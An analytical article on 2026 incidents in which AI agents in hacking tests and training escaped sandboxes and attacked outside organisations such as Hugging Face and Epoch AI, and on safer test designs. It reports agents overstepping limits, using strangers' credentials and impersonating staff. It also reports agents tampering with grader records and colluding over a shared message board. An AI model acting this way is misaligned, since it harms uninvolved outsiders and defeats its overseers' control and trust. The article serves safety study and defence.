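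Both studies found that newer models did this much less often, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Likewise, a model that attacks in a simulation may have done so because it noticed that nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such an attack as important evidence of an alignment failure, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when its targets were real.

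In its post on the study, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review of the incident. In late October, XenoSpectrum described that review as still to come, so the published analyses are by the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model.

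## Why is such a test riskier than ordinary use of the same model?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, which are both available to customers, attacked real companies during tests. AISI wrote in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts found nothing as severe as the four incidents in its hacking tests. This comparison is rough, because those hacking tests also had an internet connection by mistake. Ordinary use is also dangerous because a customer can order an attack, but several features of a maximum-capability test make a single run more likely to end in an attack on an outsider that nobody ordered.

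### Fewer barriers

Suppose an agent can attack a stranger's server only if refusal training, a safety classifier and a sandbox all fail. If each fails in one run out of 100, independently of the others, all three fail in one run out of a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the testers leave only the sandbox in place, an attack can get through in one run out of 100, which is 10,000 times as often.

These numbers are only an illustration, and real barriers are not independent. Suppose each barrier fails in one run out of 100, but one run in 1,000 involves a condition that defeats all three at once. All three then fail together about once in 1,000 runs. Removing two of them makes an attack only ten times as likely to get through, because those two were adding much less protection than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

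A mistaken belief can make several barriers fail together. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated has less reason to refuse to carry out an attack, and less reason to obey an instruction to leave real companies alone. A classifier depends less on the model's beliefs, because it can block a dangerous command whatever the model thinks. Shared equipment can also make barriers fail together. OpenAI used one package service to supply software to agents without giving them internet access. The same service connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, so its weaknesses undermined both the barrier to the internet and the barrier between agents.

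A fixed failure rate is also misleading because agents look for weaknesses. Once one agent had found a way out and shared it, the barrier no longer stopped any agent that could repeat the method. OpenAI now advises organisations never to assume that a single control is fully robust.

Testers rely most heavily on the sandbox during such a test, yet some of the tasks measure how well a model can break out of one. Forrester, a technology research firm, criticises OpenAI for treating the sandbox as reliable while pushing its models to defeat obstacles. In the Linux tasks of *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts in a restricted environment and has to break out by taking control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The paper reports that, with standard defences off, GPT-5.4 solved one of these 193 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 22.

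It is hard to say how much the disabled safeguards contributed to any one incident. According to Out-Law News, AISI's technical report lists them as one of five possible factors.

### An order to attack

ExploitGym places the flag outside the agent's "authorized scope" so that reaching it proves the attack worked. The agent therefore has to break through one boundary while respecting another, and the two can look the same from a command line. A scan may not reveal whether a server is the target or belongs to a stranger who never agreed to the attack.

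An attack is harder to notice in a hacking test than in ordinary work because actions such as guessing passwords are a normal part of the test. If an agent started guessing passwords while fixing a customer's billing program, the customer could object, a classifier could flag it, or the model itself could stop. Anthropic notes that a capture-the-flag task is by design an instruction to attack an external system. Staff may also react more slowly when the model has been told to attack. In June, OpenAI's responders traced a suspicious scan to ExploitGym and let the run continue.

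But agents can attack systems without being ordered to. In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not reach. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but it tried to break through the package service to get the files. The agents that attacked Hugging Face generally recognised that the company was out of scope. The order to attack probably made the intrusion seem more normal to them without convincing them that they had permission.

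Forrester also blames the scoring, arguing that a benchmark gives a model an incentive to look for unintended routes if it rewards success and does not penalise boundary violations. A penalty might not have helped in July, though. The agents already expected to fail if a grader caught them taking shortcuts, and many responded by looking for ways to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in such tampering.

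### Impossible tasks and long runs

Each ExploitGym task begins with an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. That may only crash the program, and turning the crash into control of the machine can be impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The agent that started the main message board had one of these targets. The program discarded the output of the flawed code, so the agent could not use it to affect anything else.

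OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This is lower than the developers' estimate, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it, so a model could have "solved" an impossible task through a different flaw.

These 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each discussed task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700, which some model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

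Impossibility may be only part of the explanation. Agents stop when they solve their task, so those that are stuck have more time to explore and find the board. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes took an average of 55 minutes. Some of OpenAI's agents could run for days. Most agents still working after a day are probably stuck, so a long time limit mainly gives extra time to the agents with the most reason to cheat.

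OpenAI also compared agents with different limits on how much reasoning they could do, some far higher than in its public products. Agents with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. This is better evidence that long runs themselves increase the risk, because the testers chose the limits. The evidence would be weaker if they gave the higher limits to harder tasks.

Large budgets also helped the agents organise. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The second agent then assigned work to others, and some of them passed parts of it on. If every agent had run out of budget after a few hours, they would have had to hand over the projects repeatedly.

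Other testers have seen agents react to impossible tasks in similar ways. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Anthropic's early version of Opus 4.6 and its internal research model also went after outsiders once they had lost their targets. But some of AISI's agents overstepped on solvable tasks too.

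OpenAI attributes its July incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, each of which was common at OpenAI before July. The benchmark contained many tasks that no model had solved, OpenAI had trained its research model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. It was therefore not very surprising that all three eventually occurred together, though OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence".

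Customers also give agents impossible tasks, sometimes by accident. But they rarely tell the agent to find a solution by hacking, and OpenAI's products give it less opportunity to keep trying.

### Realistic targets

Testers want a simulated company to resemble a real one, because otherwise the score is a poor measure of how well the model can hack real networks. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore not clear evidence to a model that it has left the simulation.

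Suppose a model is 99% sure it is in a simulation, and then finds a database of plausible customer names. If every real company has such a database but only one simulation in 100 does, the model should now think there is about a 50% chance that the company is real. If half of all simulations have one, the chance is only about 2%. The model therefore learns less from the same evidence when simulations are better. An agent doing ordinary work for a customer has less of this problem, because it has no particular reason to think the customer's database is fake.

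Even a 2% chance of stealing real people's data would be a good reason to stop and ask. Opus 4.7 also kept attacking a company that it had identified as real. Realism therefore better explains why a model might be mistaken about its surroundings than why the model was willing to take the risk.

Realistic tests also give agents a reason to go online. ExploitGym uses flaws in real software, including OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, and the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An agent can't look up a flaw in a website invented for a test, but a real flaw may have public bug reports and a patch that shows what was wrong. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default to make the exercise realistic, but an agent that gets online may be able to find it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often thought of downloading other versions of the software or searching for attack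 instructions, which led them to the package service. The first public website that an agent reached in July was an open-source project's bug tracker.

### Thousands of runs

Anthropic's July search found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent and that rate held, the chance of at least one incident would be about 0.4% in a small trial of 100 runs and nearly 99% in a large testing programme of 100,000 runs.

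Agents in a test often share equipment and sometimes have exactly the same task, so one agent's discovery can more easily help the rest. Some of OpenAI's agents with identical tasks formed teams to solve them or cheat on them, and once one agent found a weakness, hundreds could use it. The number of runs alone can't make testing riskier, because ordinary use involves far more runs.

Testers are also more likely to make mistakes when there are many tasks. OpenAI admits that the scale of its training runs makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. The same is presumably true of large test programmes. A tester who builds ten tasks can solve each one by hand first, but this is much harder with 898.

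### The newest model

Anthropic notes that safety testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Testers must therefore decide how strong the containment should be before they know how capable the model is. They can estimate its ability from earlier models, but the estimate may be too low. AISI, for example, expected no model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy range, but two did. By the time customers get a model, its developer has at least seen the test results, and some research models never reach customers.

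A developer cannot assume that its next model will behave like its last one, and the newest model is not necessarily the most likely to misbehave. In its study of cheating, AISI used an automated monitor to search the records of cyber tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model it tested attempted such actions in some runs, but how often they did so did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI thinks the details of training have a substantial effect. Anthropic's later simulations also showed large differences between models.

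The damage can increase even if the rate of attempts does not. Suppose two models each attack an outside system in 10% of runs. If the weaker one succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the stronger one in 20%, the weaker one breaks into an outside system once in 1,000 runs and the stronger one once in 50. When AISI's model tried to get into the test infrastructure, good security stopped it, but a better hacker would have a better chance of succeeding.

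### Why the incident rates cannot be ranked

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs (8.2%), while Anthropic found incidents in 6 of 141,006 (0.004%). The first rate is about 1,900 times the second, but that doesn't mean AISI's tests were 1,900 times as dangerous. There is even less reason to conclude that Anthropic's models are safer than the ones AISI tested, since nine of the ten AISI runs with unsanctioned actions used an Anthropic model.

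The two rates are not directly comparable because they cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic counted all the runs it reviewed in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many of those agents may never have gone online or had any reason to. AISI's 122 runs all took place on two cyber ranges, and every agent had internet access. AISI also examined these runs because an alert had already shown that something was wrong, which probably made its rate higher.

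Anthropic and AISI also define an incident differently. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. AISI counted any action on the live internet beyond the scope of the test, even if it had no effect. AISI's count would be much lower by Anthropic's standard, because AISI found no compromised organisation.

The incidents in each set were not all independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same company, and most of AISI's 19 actions came from one agent. Anthropic's July count also missed a seventh run. AISI cautions against generalising from so few events in such an unusual setting.

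Neither count shows what share of stuck agents with working internet access go on to attack an outsider, which would be a more useful rate. For Anthropic's tests, that share would probably be much higher than one in 23,500, because the total includes many runs in which the model had no reason to leave the exercise.

### People who never agreed to the test

Hugging Face and the developers whom AISI's agent deceived had not agreed to the tests, unlike a company that hires penetration testers. They could not inspect the sandbox or ask for the test to be changed or stopped. When Anthropic first contacted two of the organisations whose systems its models had entered, neither had noticed the intrusion, so they could not have protected themselves from any further damage.

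The harm from such a test falls unevenly on testers and outsiders. OpenAI got information about its models, but Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials because of a test it had not known about. Forrester points out that Hugging Face's responders also had to decide during the attack which AI model to trust, after commercial models refused to analyse it.

Some individuals also became involved without their knowledge or consent. OpenAI's agents used login details that people had accidentally left exposed on Hugging Face and other services. Anthropic's models got into systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so outsiders with little money or expertise for security may be especially vulnerable.

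Criminals who misuse a public model also harm people who never agreed to the risk. But the developer can use its safeguards to interfere with a criminal's orders, whereas in a test the developer or institute gives the orders itself and has switched some of those safeguards off. It also decides how much to spend on containment, although other people may suffer much of the damage if containment is weak. Testers have some reason to be careful because an accident could hurt their reputation, but only if the public finds out.

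### Limited harm and future attackers

One can object that this overstates the importance of a few accidents, since the known damage is small compared with what the agents could have done. They left Hugging Face's public models and software packages alone, Mythos 5's harmful package apparently ran only on security firms' systems, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Criminals will also get similar abilities whether or not laboratories test for them. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of offensive agents and use them in more sophisticated attacks than the one in July. On this view, it is better for the first such attacks to come from organisations that admit what happened and help to repair the damage. The incidents also helped to protect other companies that use the package service, because OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found in it to JFrog and helped to check the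 fixes.

The objection is right that the known harm was small and that we need to know what these models can do, but the harm stayed small partly by luck. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped, and nobody has explained why. In AISI's test, a student happened to notice the malicious code. Some harm may also remain unknown, since two of Anthropic's victims learned of the intrusions only because the company told them.

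An accidental attack today is just as harmful to its victim even if criminals will carry out attacks later. Only a few employees had access to OpenAI's research model, so Hugging Face had to defend itself against a model that no outside attacker could yet use. Measuring a model's abilities helps show what attackers will soon be able to do, but that benefit does not justify the intrusion, because OpenAI could have measured them on its own machines without its agents ever reaching Hugging Face.

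## Would the production safeguards have prevented the harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic both claim the safeguards on their public models would have caught or stopped what their models did in the tests. They are probably right about those incidents, mainly because the safeguards would have ended the tests early. But a model with its safeguards on could still harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke rules during ordinary office and research tasks in May, and in October agents that reportedly had safeguards on tried to attack a real website.

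| Safeguard | The developer's claim | Evidence the developer gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifiers | Would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe | OpenAI's own evaluations of the classifiers |
| OpenAI's production harness and system prompt | Can cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to under 1% of the baseline | Preliminary experiments with a test built after the incident |
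| OpenAI's auto-review | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested | Preliminary experiments on a set of recorded runs |
| Anthropic's deployed safeguards | Would have blocked the behaviour in the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July | None alongside the claim |

Each developer made these claims about its own products after the event. The main outside review of the July incident, METR (2026), did not check OpenAI's claims, and it lists the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes as out of scope. A company whose models have broken into another company also has an obvious interest in saying that its customers get something safer. The claims may still be true, but they need better support than they have so far.

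### Classifiers would have stopped the permitted task too

In ExploitGym, agents must write working attacks on real software. A classifier that blocks dangerous hacking should flag almost any competent attempt at this, whether the agent is attacking its assigned program or Hugging Face.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 dangerous actions, 990 against its assigned target and 10 against a stranger's server. A classifier that flags all 1,000 catches every forbidden attack, but 99% of its flags fall on actions the testers wanted. To separate the two kinds of attack, it would have to flag only the 10. OpenAI claims only that the classifiers would have flagged high-risk outputs, which a classifier can do without telling the two kinds apart.

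Such a blunt filter still protects outsiders when ordinary customers use the model. Someone who tried to run ExploitGym through OpenAI's public products would probably fail, and no agent would reach Hugging Face. In that sense, leaving the classifiers on during the test would have prevented the harm. But cancelling the test would have prevented it too, and with the classifiers on, the testers would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability.

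Classifiers have a hard time telling who has permission, because the text of an attack looks much the same whoever is handling it. *Refused at the Worst Moment*, a commentary by the security vendor Zenity, says commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's responders because the filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker carrying one out.

Developers loosen the filters for some customers who have a legitimate reason to ask for attacks, such as the vetted defenders who use OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. These customers' agents could also pick the wrong target. A classifier that would have ended the July test at once may not protect outsiders from such an agent, because OpenAI has to let through much more of the agent's work.

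### The prompt and the harness

OpenAI's best evidence is for its production system prompt and harness, which it compared with the lightweight prompts it uses for research. The production prompt and harness reduced attacks on systems other than the assigned target to under 1% of the baseline. This comparison is a much better test than asking whether a classifier would have flagged the outputs, because it can show whether those attacks become rarer while the model continues to hack its assigned target. It is not evidence for the classifiers, because the reduction came from the prompt and harness.

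OpenAI describes the result twice, once for ChatGPT's harness and prompt and once for Codex's. It may have tested both products or named one by mistake. The difference matters because a coding product gives a model different tools and permissions than a chat product does.

"Under 1% of the baseline" is also hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. If models originally attacked an out-of-scope system in half of all runs, they might still do so in just under 0.5%, or about 100 runs in 20,000. If the original rate was 5%, they might still do so in about 10 runs in 20,000.

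About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, since the attackers depended on trying many variations and sharing what worked. But a single agent can find a way out of a sandbox and tell the others, so the chance of an incident doesn't fall in proportion to the average agent's tendency to attack.

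OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. The model can disobey a prompt, but it can't use a tool that the harness withholds. If the prompt provided most of the protection, that protection may weaken when obeying the prompt means failing the task. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 tried to attack a forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs where the prompt had ruled out the intended solution.

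### Flagging an action and stopping it

Auto-review is better suited to preventing overreach than a hacking classifier because the reviewing model checks particular actions before they happen. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recorded run the company tested. Even a reviewer that misses some actions could stop an attack early if the first flag ended the run.

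With tens of thousands of agents, no user is waiting to confirm or reject a risky action, so the testers would have to decide in advance what a flag does. If it only blocks one action, the agent can try something else. If it sends an alert to staff, they have to recognise its importance. OpenAI's responders got an alert about ExploitGym agents on 27 June and let the run continue. More alerts might have changed their minds, or might have looked normal for a hacking test.

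Results from recorded runs could understate the benefit, because blocking an early action would have prevented many of the later ones. They could also overstate it, because the agents in the recordings were not trying to get past this reviewer. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders, though it saw little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Auto-review is also automated, and an agent that knew about it might behave differently.

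### Anthropic's shorter claim

Anthropic claims in one sentence that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". Its classifiers would plausibly have stopped a capture-the-flag task in which the model was told to break into a company. As with ExploitGym, this success would be limited, because the classifiers would also have stopped the permitted part of the task.

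Anthropic's incidents are more informative about refusal training, because the models still had it. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real, and Mythos 5 published a harmful package after recognising that doing so on the real internet would be wrong. Any protection Anthropic had in mind must therefore have come mainly from the classifiers and monitoring that were switched off. However, both exist to prevent misuse rather than overreach by the model.

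Anthropic also claimed in July that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Its later replays tested this only in part, because they began after the models were already online. But in those replays, a direct note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking the real company. The replays varied the evidence and instructions, so they are better evidence about prompts than about classifiers.

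Anthropic's statement on AISI's incident was also broad. It described a setup where the models' "normal safeguards were removed" (Shivam, *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*). AISI had disabled "some safety filters", and the models apparently still had their alignment training. A reader could easily think that AISI had tested models with no safety training.

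### Ordinary tasks in May

OpenAI's agents began to overstep their limits during training two months before the Hugging Face attack, on tasks unrelated to hacking. In the first case OpenAI describes, on 8 May, an agent tried to break through the package service to finish a spreadsheet, but it failed to reach the internet.

On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload the file. A day later, a third agent needed the same file. This agent was allowed to use the internet, and when its searches failed, it used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for the file on Hugging Face.

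By 26 May, agents had used the package service to reach the internet without permission. Other agents, working through an approved connection, found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July, but its agents were using strangers' credentials about two months before that attack, and no one had asked them to hack anything.

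OpenAI's research workloads often lack production safeguards, and these runs probably lacked them too, so these episodes don't prove that the safeguards fail. They do show that some safeguards would have had little to detect. A classifier that screens requests for hacking, for example, would not flag a request to fill in a spreadsheet. To stop the agent, a safeguard would have to examine its later actions or block its access to the package service.

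Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a post a particular time on a simulated social media site that had no function for this. The agent gave itself administrator access to the machine, changed the time and received a reward. In one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, agents probed systems outside their limits more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

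A habit learned this way is part of the model and can appear in any kind of task, so removing the classifiers for a hacking test doesn't create it. The classifiers may still stop some of the resulting actions, but OpenAI would have to change the training to deal with the cause.

Outside researchers have also found possible signs of the same behavior. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined about 30,000 scans that AI agents may have run through a web security service between November 2025 and September 2026. They found three attempts to hack public data providers: the University of New Mexico and Data USA in late May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare in June. They link at least some of the activity to groups of agents previously attributed to OpenAI.

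An agent looking for statistics has more reason to visit these sites than one doing a hacking exercise, so the attempts fit OpenAI's account of agents going too far in search of missing files. But scans alone can't show what instructions the agents had or which safeguards were on.

### Gemini agents and Epoch AI's website

An October 2026 test by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, bears more directly on the question because the company left on the safeguards built into the model's API, the interface software developers use to access the model. It gave agents an impossible task. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch AI, whose website the agents targeted, had not independently verified which models were involved.

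The agents' task was to obtain the official answers to problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, but the problems did not exist. The instructions included repeated orders never to stop or give up, but no order to attack the site. On 20 October, about 40 agents began looking for administrator credentials and private evaluation records on Epoch's live website. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had prepared. In some messages, agents pretended to be Epoch employees.

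Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs discovered the first event when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents reached the real site again. From 26 October, Epoch took part in further experiments knowing that the agents would have internet access, and the agents again tried to break in. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

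If Trajectory Labs identified the model and its settings correctly, a production API's safeguards failed to prevent repeated attempts to attack a real organisation. This is evidence against any general claim that such behaviour appears only when testers switch the safeguards off. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's or Anthropic's specific claims, because Google's safeguards may work differently. API customers also usually supply their own prompt and harness, so the provider's prompt and harness, for which OpenAI measured a large effect, were probably missing here.

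The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and few customers would ask for answers to problems that don't exist. But customers sometimes set impossible tasks by accident, and they could easily add an instruction not to give up. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs denies ever asking for intrusions or impersonation. The company admits it should have obtained Epoch's consent beforehand and used more protections.

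The safeguards may still have helped. There was no matching group of agents with the safeguards off, so nobody can tell how many of the attempted attacks they blocked, if any. The lack of stolen data doesn't show that the safeguards worked either, because Epoch's own security may have prevented the theft.

Irregular had also seen publicly available models carry out attacks without being instructed to. In the scenarios tested in Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, agents with standard tools and common kinds of prompts attacked the organisation they were working for. This supports the same conclusion about production models, although a few chosen scenarios can't show how often such attacks happen in real companies.

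### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

AISI simulated the outside world as well as the target, so it could measure overreach without putting outsiders at risk. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Nobody had requested these attacks, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

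Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, even though Astra refused far more of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. A model can therefore be better at refusing harmful requests and still do more harm that nobody asked for. The comparison is imperfect because the refusal figures may describe a different version of Astra. AISI also counted completed attacks, so Astra, the more capable hacker, could have had a higher rate without attempting more attacks than Sol.

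The test doesn't measure how much difference the classifiers make, because they were off for both models. The gap between 29.2% and 6.3% is a difference between the models. To measure the classifiers' effect, AISI would have to run Astra again with them on. The table gives three hypothetical results of that test.

| Invented result with classifiers on | Runs with an out-of-scope attack | Permitted tasks solved | What it would mean |
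|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | The classifiers end the whole test |
| B | 1% | Almost as many as before | The classifiers separate forbidden attacks from permitted ones |
| C | 29% | Almost as many as before | The classifiers make no difference to overreach |

All three results are compatible with AISI's published figures. Result A seems most likely for a hacking test with strict production classifiers, but that is a guess based on what the classifiers are for.

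### An experiment to settle the question

The missing experiment would test one model on one set of tasks, some solvable and some impossible, in a sealed simulation that includes stand-ins for outside parties. Researchers would run the model with no production safeguards, then with the classifiers, the prompt, the harness and auto-review each added separately, and finally with all four. They would use the same token budget in every condition and count the out-of-scope attacks and the permitted tasks solved.

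The experiment should include office tasks, such as spreadsheets and file searches, as well as hacking tasks. A classifier can get a perfect safety score on hacking tasks by blocking everything, so office tasks are needed to test whether it can detect an attack without interrupting legitimate work. They would also show how much the safeguards protect people from agents in ordinary use.

Small trials could detect large effects. If Astra attacks outsiders in 29.2% of runs without safeguards, 100 independent runs with safeguards and no attacks would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below about 3%. Showing that it had fallen below 1% of the 29.2% baseline would take about 1,000 runs without an attack. At $429 per run, the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, that would cost about $430,000 for each condition. Agents that can communicate would have to run in separate groups,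 with each group counted as one observation, which would raise the cost further.

A model that notices the simulation might attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it suspects its behaviour is being tested. Either reaction would distort the absolute attack rates. It would distort the comparison between conditions less, as long as the production prompt and harness don't make the simulation look more or less real. Researchers could check this by asking copies of the model in each condition whether they believe the outsiders exist.

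## Can the same ability be measured with less danger?

A hacking score depends on what an agent does to its assigned target, but the harm in 2026 came from what agents did elsewhere. Testers can therefore try to keep the conditions that produce the score and change those that endanger outsiders, such as a live internet connection, an unsolvable task, or several days without anyone reading the logs. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular have all changed how they test since July, although some of the changes they describe are only planned.

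### Switching off only the misuse filters

The smallest change is to switch off the cyber classifiers, which would block the permitted hacking, and leave in place the safeguards that keep the agent on its task. These are the model's alignment training, the production system prompt, the limits in the harness and a clear list of the systems in scope.

Instructions can make attacks on outsiders much rarer, and this option has better evidence behind it than most. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production prompt and harness sharply reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems, and a note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But in AISI's testing, Mythos 5 often broke an explicit limit when obeying it meant failing the task, so instructions can't replace containment.

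A prompt that urges caution might also make the agent hold back from attacks it is allowed to carry out, which would lower the score. A laboratory could check this by running a few dozen solvable tasks in a sealed range, once with the research prompt and once with the production prompt. If the scores match, the laboratory has no reason to use the research prompt.

Testers can also give the agent a working way to give up. Anthropic's research model quit in every replay where it could do so without penalty. Some agents will give up on tasks they could have solved, but testers can see which runs ended that way and repeat them, which is easier than finding the runs in which an agent cheated.

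### How much internet does a test need?

AISI's hacking tests used to include internet access by default, but its testers now have to justify it each time. AISI aims to keep the tests as realistic as necessary while restricting which addresses an agent can reach.

Other testers have gone further. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now train with a stored copy of the web, and that Anthropic recently disabled live web access in its internal evaluations. OpenAI set a similar rule for tests in August, under which high-risk work must have no direct or indirect route to the internet, apart from a service that supplies stored pages when a task needs them.

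An agent with a stored copy of the web can still read manuals and bug reports, but it can't open an account, write to a stranger or log in to someone else's server. Real attackers do all of these things, so the test loses some realism. The copy may also lack reports of recently discovered flaws, and like the live web, it may contain the answers to the test.

An approved list of sites is less restrictive, but it matters which sites are on it. GitHub and PyPI are obvious places to get software, but they are also where Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code. If AISI had approved GitHub without further limits, its agent could still have submitted code to the open-source project. The connection therefore has to allow downloads but block uploads, new accounts and messages. Testers could also download the tools and put them in the range before the run starts.

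The equipment that enforces the list has to be secure too. OpenAI's setup in July already resembled an approved list, since agents were supposed to get only software packages. But the agents took over the service that supplied the packages. OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace such services. It also puts one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster, so that an agent that defeats the first still faces the second. But OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical for now, because some of its monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

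The remaining option is to simulate the outside world, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra for unrequested attacks. This is the only one of these designs that lets testers watch a model complete an attack on a third party without a real victim. A simulation takes more work to build, and a model may behave differently if it notices that the targets are fake.

### One range, two designs

Suppose the laboratory that built the fictional bakery's web shop now builds the bakery's whole office network, and the model's task is to take control of the payroll server. The testers run the model 20 times with open internet access and 20 times behind a gateway that allows only downloads from a package registry, a collection of security tools and a stored database of known flaws. The model succeeds in 12 of the open runs (60%) and 9 of the restricted ones (45%).

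| Question | Open internet | Approved downloads only |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model take over the network? | Yes, in 12 of 20 runs | Yes, in 9 of 20 runs |
| Can it find its own tools? | Yes, anywhere online | Only among the approved files |
| Can it use outside accounts or deceive people? | The test can show this, but with real people | The test can't show this |
| Does it stay in scope? | Testers see what it does to strangers | Testers see what the gateway blocks |
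| Can testers repeat the test next year? | Not exactly, because the web will have changed | Yes, with the same files |

The open runs are closer to a real attacker's situation, but their score is harder to interpret. If the agent found a published solution to a similar exercise in two of its 12 successes, the 60% score would partly measure how well it searches the web. The restricted runs show what the model can do with a known set of tools, so they are better for comparing it with next year's model.

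These results don't show that the open internet helped. If the true success rate were the same in both designs, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about half the time. To reliably detect a real difference between 60% and 45%, the testers would need about 170 runs of each design. If each open run had a 2% chance of an attack on an outsider, the chance of at least one attack would be 33% over 20 open runs and 97% over 170.

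The testers may not need to know the difference, in which case the open runs would add danger without changing their decision. If the laboratory's policy is to strengthen its safeguards once a model succeeds in more than one run in five, nine successes in 20 restricted runs are enough to require stronger safeguards, because they put the true rate above 23% with 95% confidence.

If the model had instead succeeded only once behind the gateway, its true success rate could be as high as 25%, and the testers couldn't rule out that the missing tools had held it back. They could then add tools to the approved set and try again. An open connection would be worth considering only if they could name something the model needed that they couldn't copy or simulate.

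### Checks before the first run

A simple check would have exposed the fault in Irregular's tests. Before the model starts, a tester tries to contact an outside address from the model's machine. If anything answers, the machine isn't isolated. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. The check doesn't make the test less realistic or lower the model's score. Testers have to repeat it before each round, since OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

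This would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct connection and got out through another service. To find such weaknesses, somebody has to attack the containment first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes teams of its strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. According to TechCentral.ie, these exercises used hundreds of billions of tokens and found flaws that let some models leave their sandboxes and others communicate between machines that were meant to be separate. OpenAI then contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

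That is good evidence that such exercises find flaws, but it doesn't show that none are left. The exercises are also dangerous, because they order very capable agents to escape. The American guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, recommends using AI systems for this work only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. It also recommends using independent outside auditors.

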